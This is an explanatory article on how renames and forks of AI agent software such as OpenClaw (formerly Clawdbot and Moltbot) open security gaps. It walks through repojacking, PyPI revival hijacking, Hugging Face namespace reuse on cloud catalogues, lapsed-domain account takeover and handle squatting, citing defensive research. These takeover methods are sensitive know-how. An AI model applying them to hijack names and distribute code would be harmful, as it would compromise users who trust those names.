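# How renaming, forking and rebranding AI agent software weakens security and oversight

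## Names and identifiers of AI agent software

AI agent software lets a language model act, for example by running commands, reading files or sending messages. A chatbot only returns text, and any further action is up to the person who reads it. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by four properties: it keeps its state between sessions, makes multi-step plans, calls other tools and services to carry out those plans, and can do so without a person approving each step.

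Developers often rename AI agent software, companies sell it under new brands, and other people copy the code and develop it separately. Security tools, permission lists, vulnerability records and users still rely on the software's old identifiers. An identifier is any string or number used to recognise software, such as a package name, file path, domain or signing key. Identity churn is repeated change in these identifiers. After a rename, a company's tools may no longer recognise the software even if its code is unchanged, and somebody else may hold its old name.

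The fullest example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. On 30 January, when the agent was two months old, the developer and blogger Simon Willison introduced it in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026) as "Clawdbot, renamed to Moltbot, renamed to OpenClaw".

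Mistaking one program for another is more dangerous with an agent than with, say, a text editor, because of what people give the agent access to. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) lists what OpenClaw needs to work as designed: passwords, API secrets (the keys with which programs log in to online services), browser history and cookies, and every file and folder on the system. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such risks, but academic work by Li and colleagues gives a similar account. They report that OpenClaw runs commands with the full privileges of the user's account and stores credentials unencrypted. Skills, add-on packages of instructions and sometimes code that give an agent a new ability, run with the same access.

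A person who installs the wrong program under the right name gives all of this to a stranger, who doesn't have to break in to get it. A company can also make the opposite mistake. If it bans an agent by name and the agent is then renamed, a program with these powers can run on office computers without anyone looking for it.

### The identifiers of one agent

An agent like OpenClaw has at least nine identifiers, and no single party controls them all. In the table, GitHub is the site that hosts the code, npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and `~` stands for the user's home folder.

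| Identifier | OpenClaw's version | Who controls it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | OpenClaw | The maintainers, within trademark law | Users, journalists |
| Repository path | `openclaw/openclaw` | Administrators of the GitHub organisation | Contributors, build scripts, the Mac app's update feed |
| Package name | `openclaw` | npm accounts with publishing rights | Install commands, add-ons, vulnerability databases |
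| Command | `openclaw` | The package's developers, though other programs can use the same word | Users' scripts, security tools |
| Settings folder | `~/.openclaw` | The developers choose it; any program in the user's account can write to it | The agent, migration tools, security tools |
| Web page title | The title of its browser app's page | The developers, then whoever runs the copy | Services that scan the internet for installations |
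| Domain | `openclaw.ai` | Whoever holds the registration | People who download the installer |
| Social media handle | `@openclaw` on X | The account holder, under X's rules | People looking for announcements |
| Signing key | The key behind the Mac app's updates | Whoever holds its secret half | Installed copies of the Mac app |

A maintainer can change an agent's display name by editing one file. Changing most of its other identifiers depends on systems run by someone else, which have their own rules about who may have a name and what happens to it afterwards. GitHub and npm divide their names into namespaces, and one owner controls the names in each. OpenClaw keeps the code for its agent and for ClawHub, its directory of skills, in a single GitHub namespace belonging to one organisation, so whoever administers that organisation controls the code of both.

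People and software outside the project also rely on these names. The developer of an add-on for the phone service RingCentral had to rename it from `clawdbot-ringcentral` to `openclaw-ringcentral`, and Socket's *clawdbot-ringcentral* (2026) page still showed 13 weekly downloads under the old name. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *Review Request*, which proposed OpenClaw for the Linux distribution Fedora, the reviewer approved the package name because it matched npm's. Hermes Agent, another agent, can import a user's OpenClaw setup, including API keys. According to Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw*, it reads the settings folder `~/.openclaw` and also detects the older `~/.clawdbot` and `~/.moltbot`.

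Anyone who downloads software from a domain is trusting whoever controls that domain at the time. OpenClaw's *refactor*, the commit (a recorded set of code edits) that made the second rename, changed the address of the installer scripts from `molt.bot` to `openclaw.ai`. OpenClaw's announcement also gives `openclaw.ai`. But 24-7PressRelease (2026) distributed a statement in the project's name on 31 January that gave the official site as `openclaw.my`.

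The holder of the signing key uses a secret number to compute a signature for each update, and the installed app checks that signature against a matching public number before it accepts the file. A stranger can register a similar domain in minutes but cannot produce the signature without the secret number. OpenClaw (2026) delivers updates to its Mac app through a feed that carries such signatures. The signatures protect people who already have the genuine app, but not people who are about to download a fake one.

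### Renames, rebrands, forks and changes of owner

A rename continues the same project or product under a different name. The display name changes, and usually the repository path, package name, command, domain and handles do too, while the code's history and the people behind it carry over. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* that OpenClaw's three names refer to one codebase and one repository, whose previous addresses redirect to the current one. A signing key can stay the same after a rename because it isn't derived from the product's name.

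In a rebrand, a company sells or presents a product under a new name, sometimes after buying it. The company may change only the display name and domain, and leave the package, command and folder names as they were. A tool that matches on those names still works, but a person reading the label won't recognize the product. In February 2026 Kris Marszalek, the founder of AI.com, advertised that site's product as a secure and easy "implementation of OpenClaw". Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware, because visitors could only reserve a handle. There was no program yet to check for OpenClaw's identifiers.

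A fork is a copy of a project's code that other people develop separately, usually under a different name. The repository path is the only identifier certain to differ, because the copy has a new location on the code host. Everything else stays the same until the fork's developers edit it, and some never do. GitHub's *Clawdbot* page for the user `gy` shows the label "forked from openclaw/openclaw" above an introduction still headed Clawdbot, because GitHub displays the parent's current path while the copied text keeps the old name. Li and colleagues count more than 50 forks and other derivatives of OpenClaw.

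Of the four changes, a change of owner is the hardest to notice from outside, because it can leave every visible identifier the same. Steinberger took a job at OpenAI in February 2026, and the project announced a foundation to look after the software. That August, Rudolph, the foundation's community manager, announced a major release in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), which appeared on the same domain and linked to the same repository. A tool that compares names would not detect the change, even though a different body was now responsible for the software.

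### OpenClaw's names and dates

The best dates come from Git, which records each edit to the code with a timestamp. Willison (2026) used a script to track changes to the first line of the project's README, the file that introduces it to visitors. The heading went through five names in 67 days: Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS from 3 December, CLAWDBOT from 4 January 2026 (in ordinary capitals from 10 January), Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. Li and colleagues say the project launched in November as Clawdbot. This conflicts with the log, but the project's own announcement also places the name "Clawd" in November, so the nickname may be older than the heading.

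| Name | Heading from | GitHub repository | Package and command | Settings folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clawdbot | 4 January 2026 | `clawdbot/clawdbot` or `steipete/clawdbot` (unofficial guides differ) | `clawdbot` | `~/.clawdbot` |
| Moltbot | 27 January 2026 | `moltbot/moltbot` | `moltbot`, in the project's instructions | `~/.clawdbot` |
| OpenClaw | 30 January 2026 (29 January in the US) | `openclaw/openclaw` | `openclaw` | `~/.clawdbot` at first, in the project's instructions; later `~/.openclaw` |

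The first repository path is the least reliable entry because sources disagree on it. An unofficial guide published under the name OpenClaw (2025) gives `clawdbot/clawdbot`, while clawdbotquickstart.pages.dev's *Clawdbot → OpenClaw → OpenClaw* gives `steipete/clawdbot`. Each path may have been correct in different weeks.

The first rename came after Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, objected to "Clawd". Steinberger's community picked Moltbot in a hurried discussion at five in the morning. The second rename, to OpenClaw, was voluntary. The project explained in its announcement that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue", and that this time it had searched for trademarks, bought domains and written migration code beforehand.

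Sources differ by a day on the date of that second rename because of time zones. The log records the new heading at 03:15 Central European Time on 30 January, when it was still the evening of the 29th in the United States. Li and colleagues give 29 January. Weidener and colleagues give the 30th, as does Padmanabhan (2026) in *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time*, a press report from Delhi. The project's own release is numbered 2026.1.29, but the update feed dates it 30 January. By the log's timestamps, the name Moltbot lasted just under 56 hours, less than the three days given in most retellings. Anyone reconstructing an incident from that week needs the hour and time zone as well as the date.

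The settings folder was renamed later than the rest of the project. Under Clawdbot it was `~/.clawdbot`, and Clawdbot's documentation from January 2026 describes a repair command that moved settings there from an even older folder, `~/.clawdis`. After the project became Moltbot, its instructions still placed credentials in `~/.clawdbot`. The commit for the second rename changed the login command in the same line of the instructions from `moltbot login` to `openclaw login` but left the folder unchanged, so for a time OpenClaw's instructions also placed credentials in `~/.clawdbot`.

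### Four failures

The four failures described below occur when an identifier changes but the things that depend on it do not. Many of those things are rules. A detection rule is a stored query that raises an alert when recorded activity matches it. Allowlists and blocklists are lists of software, accounts or addresses that an organisation permits or refuses, and each entry acts as a rule.

1. A rule misses the software. The restart instructions that OpenClaw replaced in its rename commit stopped any process matching `moltbot-gateway`; run against the renamed program, that line stops nothing and reports no error.
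2. A rule catches the wrong software. The malicious npm package `@shadanai/openclaw` writes to `~/.openclaw`, as OSV's *MAL-2026-4441* (2026) documents, so a rule that takes the folder as proof of OpenClaw matches the malicious package too.
3. A stranger takes over the old name. Scammers control the original `@clawdbot` handle on X, according to the software vendor's page Morph's *Clawdbot* (2026), having seized it during the first rename.
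4. Records of one product no longer join up. One OpenClaw flaw ended up with two advisories, and GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) files the withdrawn duplicate under the package name `clawdbot`.

The harm from a match that is too broad depends on the list. On a blocklist it stops harmless programs and people complain, but on an allowlist it lets a hostile program through, probably without complaints. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Shadanai/Openclaw package* (2026) advises treating that package as entirely malicious, because several of its versions carried a trojan that gives an outsider remote control of the machine. In the package's name, `@shadanai` is a namespace, and its owner can put any word after it, including the name of somebody else's product.

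Name squatting is registering a name that people associate with someone else's project, or a near copy of that name. A squatter can do this without waiting for the owner to give the name up. The npm record for the package `clawbot`, one letter short of Clawdbot, includes the description "ClawBot is now OpenClaw" but then refers readers to `@cmdop/node`, a different product. The record also includes a valid-looking signature. npm generates that signature itself, so it shows that the file came from npm but not whether the OpenClaw project was involved.

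The fourth failure mostly concerns databases. CVE is the public numbering system for known software vulnerabilities, and a GHSA is a vulnerability advisory published through GitHub, with or without a CVE number. To match an advisory to the software on a computer, tools need a machine-readable name for the product. Two common naming schemes are CPE, which uses vendor and product, and purl, which uses package registry and package name. In purl, Clawdbot is `pkg:npm/clawdbot` and OpenClaw is `pkg:npm/openclaw`, so a program comparing the two strings treats them as different products. The duplicate advisory dates from 2 February, after both renames, but it was presumably filed under the old name because the flaw affected versions before 2026.1.29, when the package still had that name.

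Keeping an old identifier can keep records linked after a rename. In August 2026, AlternativeTo's *OpenClaw 2.0 has been launched with easier setup* (2026), a news item in a software directory, still linked to OpenClaw's entry at an address containing `clawdbot`, so one entry served both names. Replacing the old name everywhere can do more damage, because it can erase the record of what the software used to be called. Someone appears to have replaced every "Moltbot" in one guide with "OpenClaw", so its title now reads "Clawdbot → OpenClaw → OpenClaw". The project seems to have done the same to its own changelog, which records renaming the package to `openclaw` and adding an `openclaw` compatibility shim, a small stand-in that keeps an old command working. The entry no longer shows which old command that was.

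## What happens to a name after its owner gives it up

A project can give up a name by renaming itself or by deleting an account or package. The company that hosts the name then decides whether requests for it still reach the project and when someone else may register it. Users notice when requests fail and look for the new address, but if the host redirects the requests, nothing seems wrong and the old address can stay in scripts and instructions for years. Anyone who later registers the name receives whatever people and programs still send to it.

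| Host and event | Requests for the old name | When a stranger can register it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: account renamed | Redirect to the new address | At once | GitHub permanently retires the addresses of heavily used repositories |
| GitHub: account deleted | Fail | After 90 days | The same |
| npm: package deleted | Fail | After 24 hours | Owners can't freely delete packages that others use |
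| PyPI: project deleted | Fail | At once | A warning to the owner; staff can ban a name |
| Hugging Face: model transferred, then old account deleted | Redirect to the new owner | Once the old account is gone | Users can ask for one exact version |
| Web domain: registration lapses | Fail | When the registry releases it | None after release |

### Repojacking

GitHub's *Repository redirects are here*, the 2013 announcement of the feature, covers renamed repositories, renamed accounts and transfers between accounts. Redirects apply to web links and also to the Git commands with which programs download code. In repojacking, someone registers an abandoned account name and so receives requests meant for the old repository. The security company Aqua found a case at Google, which it described in *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking* (2023). An attack on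 it would have gone like this:

1. Socratic, an education company, publishes a maths library at `socraticorg/mathsteps`.
2. Google buys Socratic in 2018. The library moves to `google/mathsteps`, and GitHub redirects the old address there.
3. The account name `socraticorg` becomes free.
4. Google's own instructions still tell people to download the code from `socraticorg/mathsteps`. The redirect makes this work, so nobody corrects them.
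5. An attacker registers `socraticorg` and creates a repository called `mathsteps`. GitHub drops the redirect, because a real repository now exists at that address.
6. The next person to follow the instructions downloads the attacker's code, and the install command runs it.

Aqua found the case at step 4, when the name was still free, and Google fixed the problem after Aqua reported it. In another case, the README of an extension for the code editor VS Code sent users to a GitHub download under an old organisation name that anyone could have registered. If an attacker had registered it, those users would have installed the attacker's extension from GitHub without going through the editor's marketplace.

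According to GitHub's *Username changes*, anyone can claim an old username after a rename. If the new holder creates a repository with the same name as one of the previous owner's, the old links stop redirecting to the original repository. GitHub's *Personal account reference* explains that a deleted account's name stays locked for 90 days.

The main protection is retirement, in which GitHub permanently blocks the old combination of owner and repository name. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, this happens if people cloned (downloaded a full copy of) the repository more than 100 times in the week before the rename. GitHub also retires the name if the repository was used more than 100 times in GitHub Actions (GitHub's automation service) or if it contains an action listed on GitHub's Marketplace. Anyone who tries to recreate a retired repository gets an error message.

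Under this rule, GitHub counts only clones from the week before the rename. As Aqua points out, a small project can become popular after a large company takes it over, and its old address is then unprotected. The rule also covers only the combination of account and repository name, not the account name alone. `moltbot/moltbot` very likely passed 100 clones in the week before OpenClaw dropped that name, so GitHub would have retired it. But if the account name `moltbot` came free, a stranger could still register it and publish something like `moltbot/installer`, much as scammers took Clawdbot's handle on X.

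Researchers have also found ways around the retirement check, so Aqua advises organisations to keep their old account name as a placeholder. But a 2021 copy of GitHub's username policy forbids holding inactive account names for future use and lets GitHub remove such accounts without notice. A maintainer who keeps an old name as a placeholder would be relying on GitHub not to enforce the rule.

GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns that calls to an action, a reusable step that developers plug into GitHub's automation service, fail with "repository not found" if the action's repository has been renamed. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), however, describes redirects for actions that keep working and that an attacker can take over by registering the old account name. Both may be right, since GitHub's warning concerns a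 renamed repository and the paper concerns a renamed account. A failed call is annoying but safer than a redirect, because the developer has to find the new address.

### How many GitHub names are open

Aqua's 2023 count is the largest and the roughest. Its researchers sampled one percent of the 125 million distinct repository names in a public archive of GitHub activity for June 2019. They called a repository vulnerable if its address redirected and the old account name no longer existed. Of the 1.25 million names sampled, 36,983 (about 3%) met this definition, and Aqua extrapolated that to millions across GitHub. It deliberately ignored retirement because attackers had got around it before, so some of those names would have produced GitHub's error message.

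In *Supply Chain Insecurity*, Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026) found a way to check whether GitHub has retired a repository name without breaking the redirect. They registered the available account name and typed the old repository name into GitHub's creation form, but didn't create the repository. The form shows whether the name is retired, and the redirect keeps working as long as nobody creates the repository.

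Schmidt and colleagues studied CocoaPods, a directory of code libraries for iPhone apps, which lists each library's location but doesn't store the code. Of the 83,632 GitHub addresses in it, 5,056 (6%) were abandoned. They ran the form test by hand on the 236 abandoned addresses that redirected to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and could have registered 186 of them. Even among these fairly popular projects, retirement had protected only about one in five. Forty-two of the 186 led to projects with more than 1,000 stars. Stars don't count towards retirement, and the researchers suspect that many of these projects changed their names before they were busy enough to qualify.

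Only 80 of the 9,212 iPhone apps in the dataset used a library with an abandoned GitHub address, although three of the 80 had over 100 million installations, judging by their Android versions. A library can protect its users by naming the exact commit to download, since an attacker can't produce different code with the same commit identifier, but only 33 of the 5,137 vulnerable libraries did this in every version. CocoaPods planned to become read-only from December 2026, which would stop new entries but presumably also stop owners from correcting old addresses.

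The same problem also affects AI agents through the directories where people find skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Two of the marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly point to other people's GitHub repositories, and their command-line tools download skills from there. The study applied the creation-form test to abandoned repositories with five or more stars and found that a stranger could recreate seven of them, which together supplied 121 skills.

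Most of these skills had few users. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. But a skill runs with the agent's access, so even one download could do serious harm if that agent can reach sensitive data or systems. Holzbauer and colleagues kept the account names they had registered, so no one else can use them. ClawHub, OpenClaw's own directory, stores and serves the skill files itself, so an attacker can't replace a skill there by taking over an old GitHub address.

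Tool servers show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra functions, such as sending email, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In mid-2025, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined four directories that list such servers and link to their code, nearly always on GitHub. It found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which pointed to GitHub accounts that had disappeared. Another 304 links still worked, but only because GitHub redirected them from account names that nobody held.

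These 516 cases are candidates for takeover, because Li and Gao checked only whether each GitHub account existed. Some of the deleted names may still have been inside the 90-day lock, and GitHub may have retired some of the addresses. Li and Gao also found 139 servers that were listed again under the new account while the old entry stayed up. Users of those directories see two entries for one server, and a stranger could take over the older one.

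### npm and the kik dispute

npm's rules on deletion go back to a fight over one name. In March 2016 the messaging company Kik wanted the package name `kik`, which belonged to a developer called Azer Koçulu. He refused to give it up, npm transferred it to the company anyway, and he deleted all his packages in protest. One of them was `left-pad`, eleven lines of code that add characters to the front of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and their installations began to fail. Most of those projects had no connection with Kik or with the package called `kik`.

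Within days npm restricted deletion. Owners could still remove a version in its first 24 hours, but after that they had to ask npm's support staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other people's installations. If every version of a package was removed, npm would replace it with a placeholder, as InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* (2016) also reported.

npm changed its rules again after it deleted some packages as spam and other people re-registered the names. InfoQ (2018) reported that the replacements were harmless, but any of them could have carried malicious code into projects that still depended on the old package. npm already had a safeguard against quick reuse of deleted names, but it had exempted spam so that spammers couldn't tie up good names. It then imposed a 24-hour wait before anyone could republish a deleted name, whatever the reason for the deletion.

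npm's current policy still includes the wait. An owner can delete a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package on npm depends on it. After 72 hours, the package must also have a single maintainer and have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can reuse a package's version number, even after deletion. For packages that don't meet these conditions, npm recommends deprecation, which keeps the package available and shows the owner's warning at each download.

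These conditions protect popular packages much better than small ones. `clawdbot` would almost certainly have had too many downloads to delete. The RingCentral add-on `clawdbot-ringcentral` has 13 weekly downloads, far below the limit. If its developer is the only maintainer and no other package depends on it, they could delete it. A day later, a stranger could publish a new package under that name to the few people still installing it.

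npm has also reduced what a hijacked address can do. Version 12 of its install program, released in July 2026, no longer runs a package's install scripts by default, and by default refuses dependencies that come from GitHub or other web addresses. Schmidt and colleagues count both changes as mitigations. A developer can switch either one back on, and malicious code inside a package still runs when somebody uses the package.

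### PyPI

PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, makes a name available as soon as its owner deletes the project. For *Revival Hijack* (2024), the security company JFrog published a package as version 1.0.0 from one account, deleted it, and published different code under the same name as version 4.0.0 from another account. Python's installer, pip, listed the second package as an ordinary update to the first and installed it without a warning.

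JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted names that anyone could register. About 22,000 remained after it removed spam and malware and kept only packages with either more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. A package that hardly anybody used could therefore pass the filter if it had stayed up for more than six months.

To find out whether anyone still requested deleted packages, JFrog registered the most downloaded of the abandoned names in May 2024 and published empty packages under them. These were downloaded almost 200,000 times in three months. About nine in ten downloads were of a single package, `jaydebeapi3`, which a plugin for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA was recommending in place of the popular `jaydebeapi`. The total therefore mostly reflects one bad recommendation, rather than demand for deleted packages in general. But JFrog also gave its packages the very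 low version number 0.0.0.1 so that existing installations wouldn't update to them. An attacker would choose a high number and reach those users too.

When JFrog reported the problem, PyPI's security team replied that PyPI warns owners before deletion and stops anyone from replacing a version that already existed. The Python community had been discussing a stricter rule since July 2022 without reaching a decision. PyPI also blocks new names that look too much like existing ones, but that check doesn't help once the owner deletes the original. *Revival Hijacking*, a later post by Protsenko, still describes deleted names as open to anyone.

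### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models. A model's full name consists of its author's account name and the model's own name, and many programs download models by full name alone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. If the author had transferred a model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirected requests there until someone recreated the old name, as GitHub does.

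They tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogues let customers run Hugging Face models with a few clicks. Both catalogues listed several models whose owners' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the free names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed the model from the catalogue, they gained control of the environment it ran in. On Google's service this was a container with limited access, but on Microsoft's they obtained the permissions of the deployed service, which could be a first step into a customer's other systems.

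Google has scanned its catalogue daily since Unit 42's report in February 2025, and blocks deployment of models whose authors have gone. This doesn't protect programs that fetch models directly from Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano considered the underlying problem unsolved in September 2025. They also reported finding reusable names in thousands of open-source repositories, but gave no exact count. Developers can protect themselves by specifying a commit along with the model's name, so that a replacement under the same name doesn't load.

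### Web domains

A domain registration lapses when its holder stops paying, and someone else can eventually buy the domain. There is no redirect in the meantime, so the address usually stops working for a while before a takeover. Schmidt and colleagues think this outage makes a domain takeover easier to notice than a GitHub takeover. They found that 83 of the 1,969 domains hosting code for CocoaPods libraries had lapsed.

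Lapsed email domains were the more serious finding, because they can give a stranger control of an account. CocoaPods has no passwords and instead emails a library's owner a sign-in link, so whoever buys the domain of an old email address can receive that link. The researchers found 107 such domains for sale, which together controlled 213 libraries, and 97 of the apps in their dataset used at least one of those libraries. They bought two of the domains to prevent others from buying them. npm is similarly exposed because it resets passwords by email and leaves the second login factor optional. PyPI requires a second factor, so control of the email address isn't enough to take over an account.

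OpenClaw hosted its installer scripts at `molt.bot` before its second rename, and guides written that week may still send people there. If the project stops paying for the domain, whoever registers it next can decide what those people install.

### A takeover by an attacker

Nearly all the names in these studies were open to takeover, but that does not mean attackers had taken them. Aqua claimed several old GitHub names to show this could be done, and its test code ran a few times on systems connected to large companies. Aqua writes that attackers actively use repojacking, but it describes no such attack. JFrog does document one, against the PyPI package `pingdomv3`, which let Python programs use the website-monitoring service Pingdom.

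The package's author had stopped working on it in 2020. On 27 March 2024 they published a last version that only displayed a message asking people to stop using the package. Three days later they deleted the project, which removed the warning and freed the name. Almost immediately an account called Jinnis registered the name and published version 1.0.0, described as a redevelopment although the original code was unchanged.

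The malicious update followed on 12 April. If it was running inside Jenkins, a system that companies use to build and test software automatically, it downloaded more code from the attacker's server and ran it. JFrog's scanners caught the update the same day, but the server returned nothing when the researchers tried to fetch that code, so they never learned what it did. They also found no count of victims. PyPI's staff deleted every version and banned reuse of the name. JFrog argues that PyPI could prevent such attacks by automatically banning reuse of every deleted name.

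## Carrying out a rename safely

A maintainer who renames a widely used agent has to change its name on several services, and strangers may be waiting to register any name that becomes available. Peter Steinberger renamed his agent twice in one week of January 2026, handling the first rename badly and the second fairly well. He described both soon afterwards in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*.

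Whoever typed the transcript misheard many of the names. Moltbot appears as "Mod Bot", npm as "MBM" and Anthropic as "Entropik". "Clawd" mostly appears as "Claude", which is confusing because the story is about those two words being too similar. The host says in his introduction that Anthropic asked for the change to OpenClaw, but it had only objected to the earlier name.

### The first rename

Steinberger asked Anthropic for two days to find a new name, because he needed one that was free as a web domain and on X, npm, GitHub and Docker's registry, which stores ready-to-run copies of software. He hardly slept for two nights. Then he learned from a second email, still polite, that the lawyers were getting uneasy. He chose Moltbot because he already had a set of domains for it.

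Moltbot's documentation gives a shorter version, in which Anthropic's email arrived at 5am on 27 January and Steinberger decided at 6:14. The two accounts are consistent if the 5am email was the second one.

He then renamed the accounts by hand, one after another. For X, he sensibly prepared two browser windows. One had the project's account, ready to change from `@clawdbot` to the new name, and the other had an empty account, ready to take `@clawdbot` as soon as it came free. Moving the mouse between the windows took about five seconds, and somebody's script registered the handle in that time.

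| Service | What went wrong | Gap | What strangers took | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | He released the old handle before the spare account could take it | About 5 seconds | `@clawdbot`, which they used to promote crypto tokens and spread malware | About a day |
| GitHub | He renamed his personal account by mistake | About 30 seconds | `steipete`, which they used to spread malware | A few hours |
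| npm | He had reserved an account but not the main package name | About a minute, during the upload | The package name, presumably `moltbot` | He gives no time, but calls it harder than GitHub |

The npm loss differed from the other two. Steinberger already owned the package `clawdbot`, so he almost certainly lost the new name, which anyone watching his accounts could have seen by then. Publishing a placeholder package a day earlier would have prevented this.

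The recovery times are probably shorter than most maintainers could expect, because Steinberger had friends at X and GitHub who advocated for him. Even so, GitHub's staff ran into bugs in its system while restoring the account. Steinberger says he came close to deleting the project.

Steinberger very likely lost his personal GitHub account, not the project's organisation account. In a post from 27 January, which IBTimes UK's *Moltbot Is Here* reproduces, he wrote, "This only affected my personal account, not the org". Moltbot's documentation names the account as `steipete`, and TechRadar's *Moltbot briefly becomes the internet's favorite AI chatbot after chaotic rebrand* also says he renamed his personal account by accident. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot's rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* says attackers grabbed the organisation account, which would have been much worse because the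 agent's code belonged to it. But the Steinberger post it quotes says only that he "messed up the GitHub rename".

It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* adds that he made the mistake in a panic after losing the X handle. The first loss helped cause the second, which is a good reason to write the steps down beforehand and have a second person check each one.

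What happened to `@clawdbot` is less clear. Steinberger says X's staff took about a day to fix the problem and set up a redirect, and Malwarebytes also describes the handle as reclaimed. Tenable, another security company, wrote after the second rename that scammers were still using it. Tenable may have been repeating early reports, but a user who saw a post from `@clawdbot` that week had no reliable way to tell who controlled the account.

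The project renamed its code last. According to the log that Willison (2026) published, the README's heading changed to Moltbot at 13:37 US Eastern time on 27 January, when it was already evening in Vienna, so for much of that day the project's accounts used the new name while its code still used the old one. Steinberger had not finished renaming ClawdHub, the skills directory, when he dropped the name Moltbot.

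### The second rename

For the second rename, Steinberger and a few contributors listed every name they had to register before anyone else heard about it. He kept searching X for "OpenClaw" to see whether the name had leaked. He also created a few decoy names, presumably so that people watching his registrations couldn't tell which one he meant to use. He estimates that the secrecy took about ten hours.

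The trademark search was also more thorough. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent* reports that before the first rename, Steinberger had looked up "Clawdbot" himself and concluded that "There's no trademark for this". Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces "Clawdbot" to Rebrand as "Moltbot"* points out that a search for an exact match misses names that sound like an existing trademark. The site appears to sell trademark services, but its point is valid, since "Clawd" and "Claude" sound the same. Dropping the "d" wouldn't have helped either, because Steinberger said he wasn't allowed to use "Clawbot".

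He told TechCrunch that for OpenClaw he got help with the search and asked OpenAI for permission "just to be sure" (*OpenClaw's AI assistants are now building their own social network*). In the podcast he says he phoned "Sam", evidently Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He doubted that OpenAI could claim the name, but calling was much less work than a third rename.

Someone had held the handle `@openclaw` on X since at least 2016 without using it. Steinberger paid $10,000 for a business account, which let him claim it. He also spent what he calls quite a bit of money on domains but didn't get the `.com`. Most volunteer projects can't pay that much, so they should check whether the handle is available before they settle on a name.

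Changing the code took about another ten hours, and this time it came before the public switch. Steinberger gave the job to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because he wanted the name changed inside the program as well as on the surface, which is harder than a search and replace. He asked GitHub to make all its changes at once, but that didn't happen, so he changed GitHub first and the other services straight after. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the team moved the repository, the X handle, the npm packages and the documentation in three hours.

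Steinberger says that almost nothing went wrong, and that seems to be true of the accounts. The one failure he mentions is that someone copied the website and used the copy to spread malware. In the same passage, he says that trademark rules kept him from getting "OpenClaw.AI". This must be another transcription error, because the project announced its new name on that domain. He was probably talking about an old domain with "clawd" in it, since he goes on to complain about having to give up such domains.

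Some old names remained in the code. In the notes for its first release under the new name, OpenClaw (2026) lists labels for background services and mobile apps that now begin with `bot.molt`, after the name the project had just dropped. OpenClaw's rename commit also left a test setting named `CLAWDBOT_LIVE_TEST`. The same commit kept `clawdbot/plugin-sdk`, the name add-ons use to load the agent's shared code. Keeping that name was sensible because changing it would have broken add-ons that other people had written.

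That release also removed the option to run the agent's gateway, the background process that connects it to chat apps, without a password or token. This made the agent safer, but a user whose agent stopped working after the update had to work out whether the rename or the new password rule had caused the failure. A maintainer who can choose should make such a change a week before or after the rename.

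In other places the replacement went too far. Moltbot's documentation recorded that bots took `@clawdbot` during the first rename. OpenClaw's later version of the same page gives the stolen handle as `@openclaw`, and says Steinberger chose the name "openclaw" at 6:14 on 27 January, three days too early. As with the changelog, a search and replace almost certainly caused these errors. Anyone who uses the page to investigate the theft would now suspect the project's genuine account.

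### Trademark owners and redirects

Steinberger says he had to hand the old domains to Anthropic and couldn't keep redirects on them, so visitors would soon get a "not found" error. He thought there must be a safer way, because those visitors would then search the web and might land on a malware site.

Anthropic declined to comment to TechCrunch on the renames, and Steinberger appears to be the only source for the redirect terms. Anthropic's likely reasons for those terms are still easy to infer. Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026), which covers another of the company's disputes, quotes a commentator who says that "Trademark law is all about preventing confusion". Someone who types an address containing "clawd" and arrives at OpenClaw may well assume that Anthropic makes it or vouches for it. If the agent then leaks that person's passwords, Anthropic gets some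 of the blame. A redirect also lets the project keep visitors, and often a place in search results, that it gained under the disputed name.

But a dead page also causes confusion. Many people who ran Clawdbot used it with Claude and kept their Anthropic keys in its settings. If they look for the project and install a fake, whoever made it gets access to their Anthropic accounts. Anthropic therefore has its own reasons to care where those visitors go next.

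| Terms for the old domain | Effect on people looking for the project | Effect on scripts that use the old address | Effect on the trademark owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead page | They search the web and may find a fake | They fail, and someone has to fix them | No link with the project remains |
| Redirect for a fixed period, such as 90 days | They reach the real site until the period ends | They keep working, then fail | Some confusion, with an end date |
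| Permanent redirect | They always reach the real site | They keep working, and nobody corrects them | The project benefits from the disputed name indefinitely |
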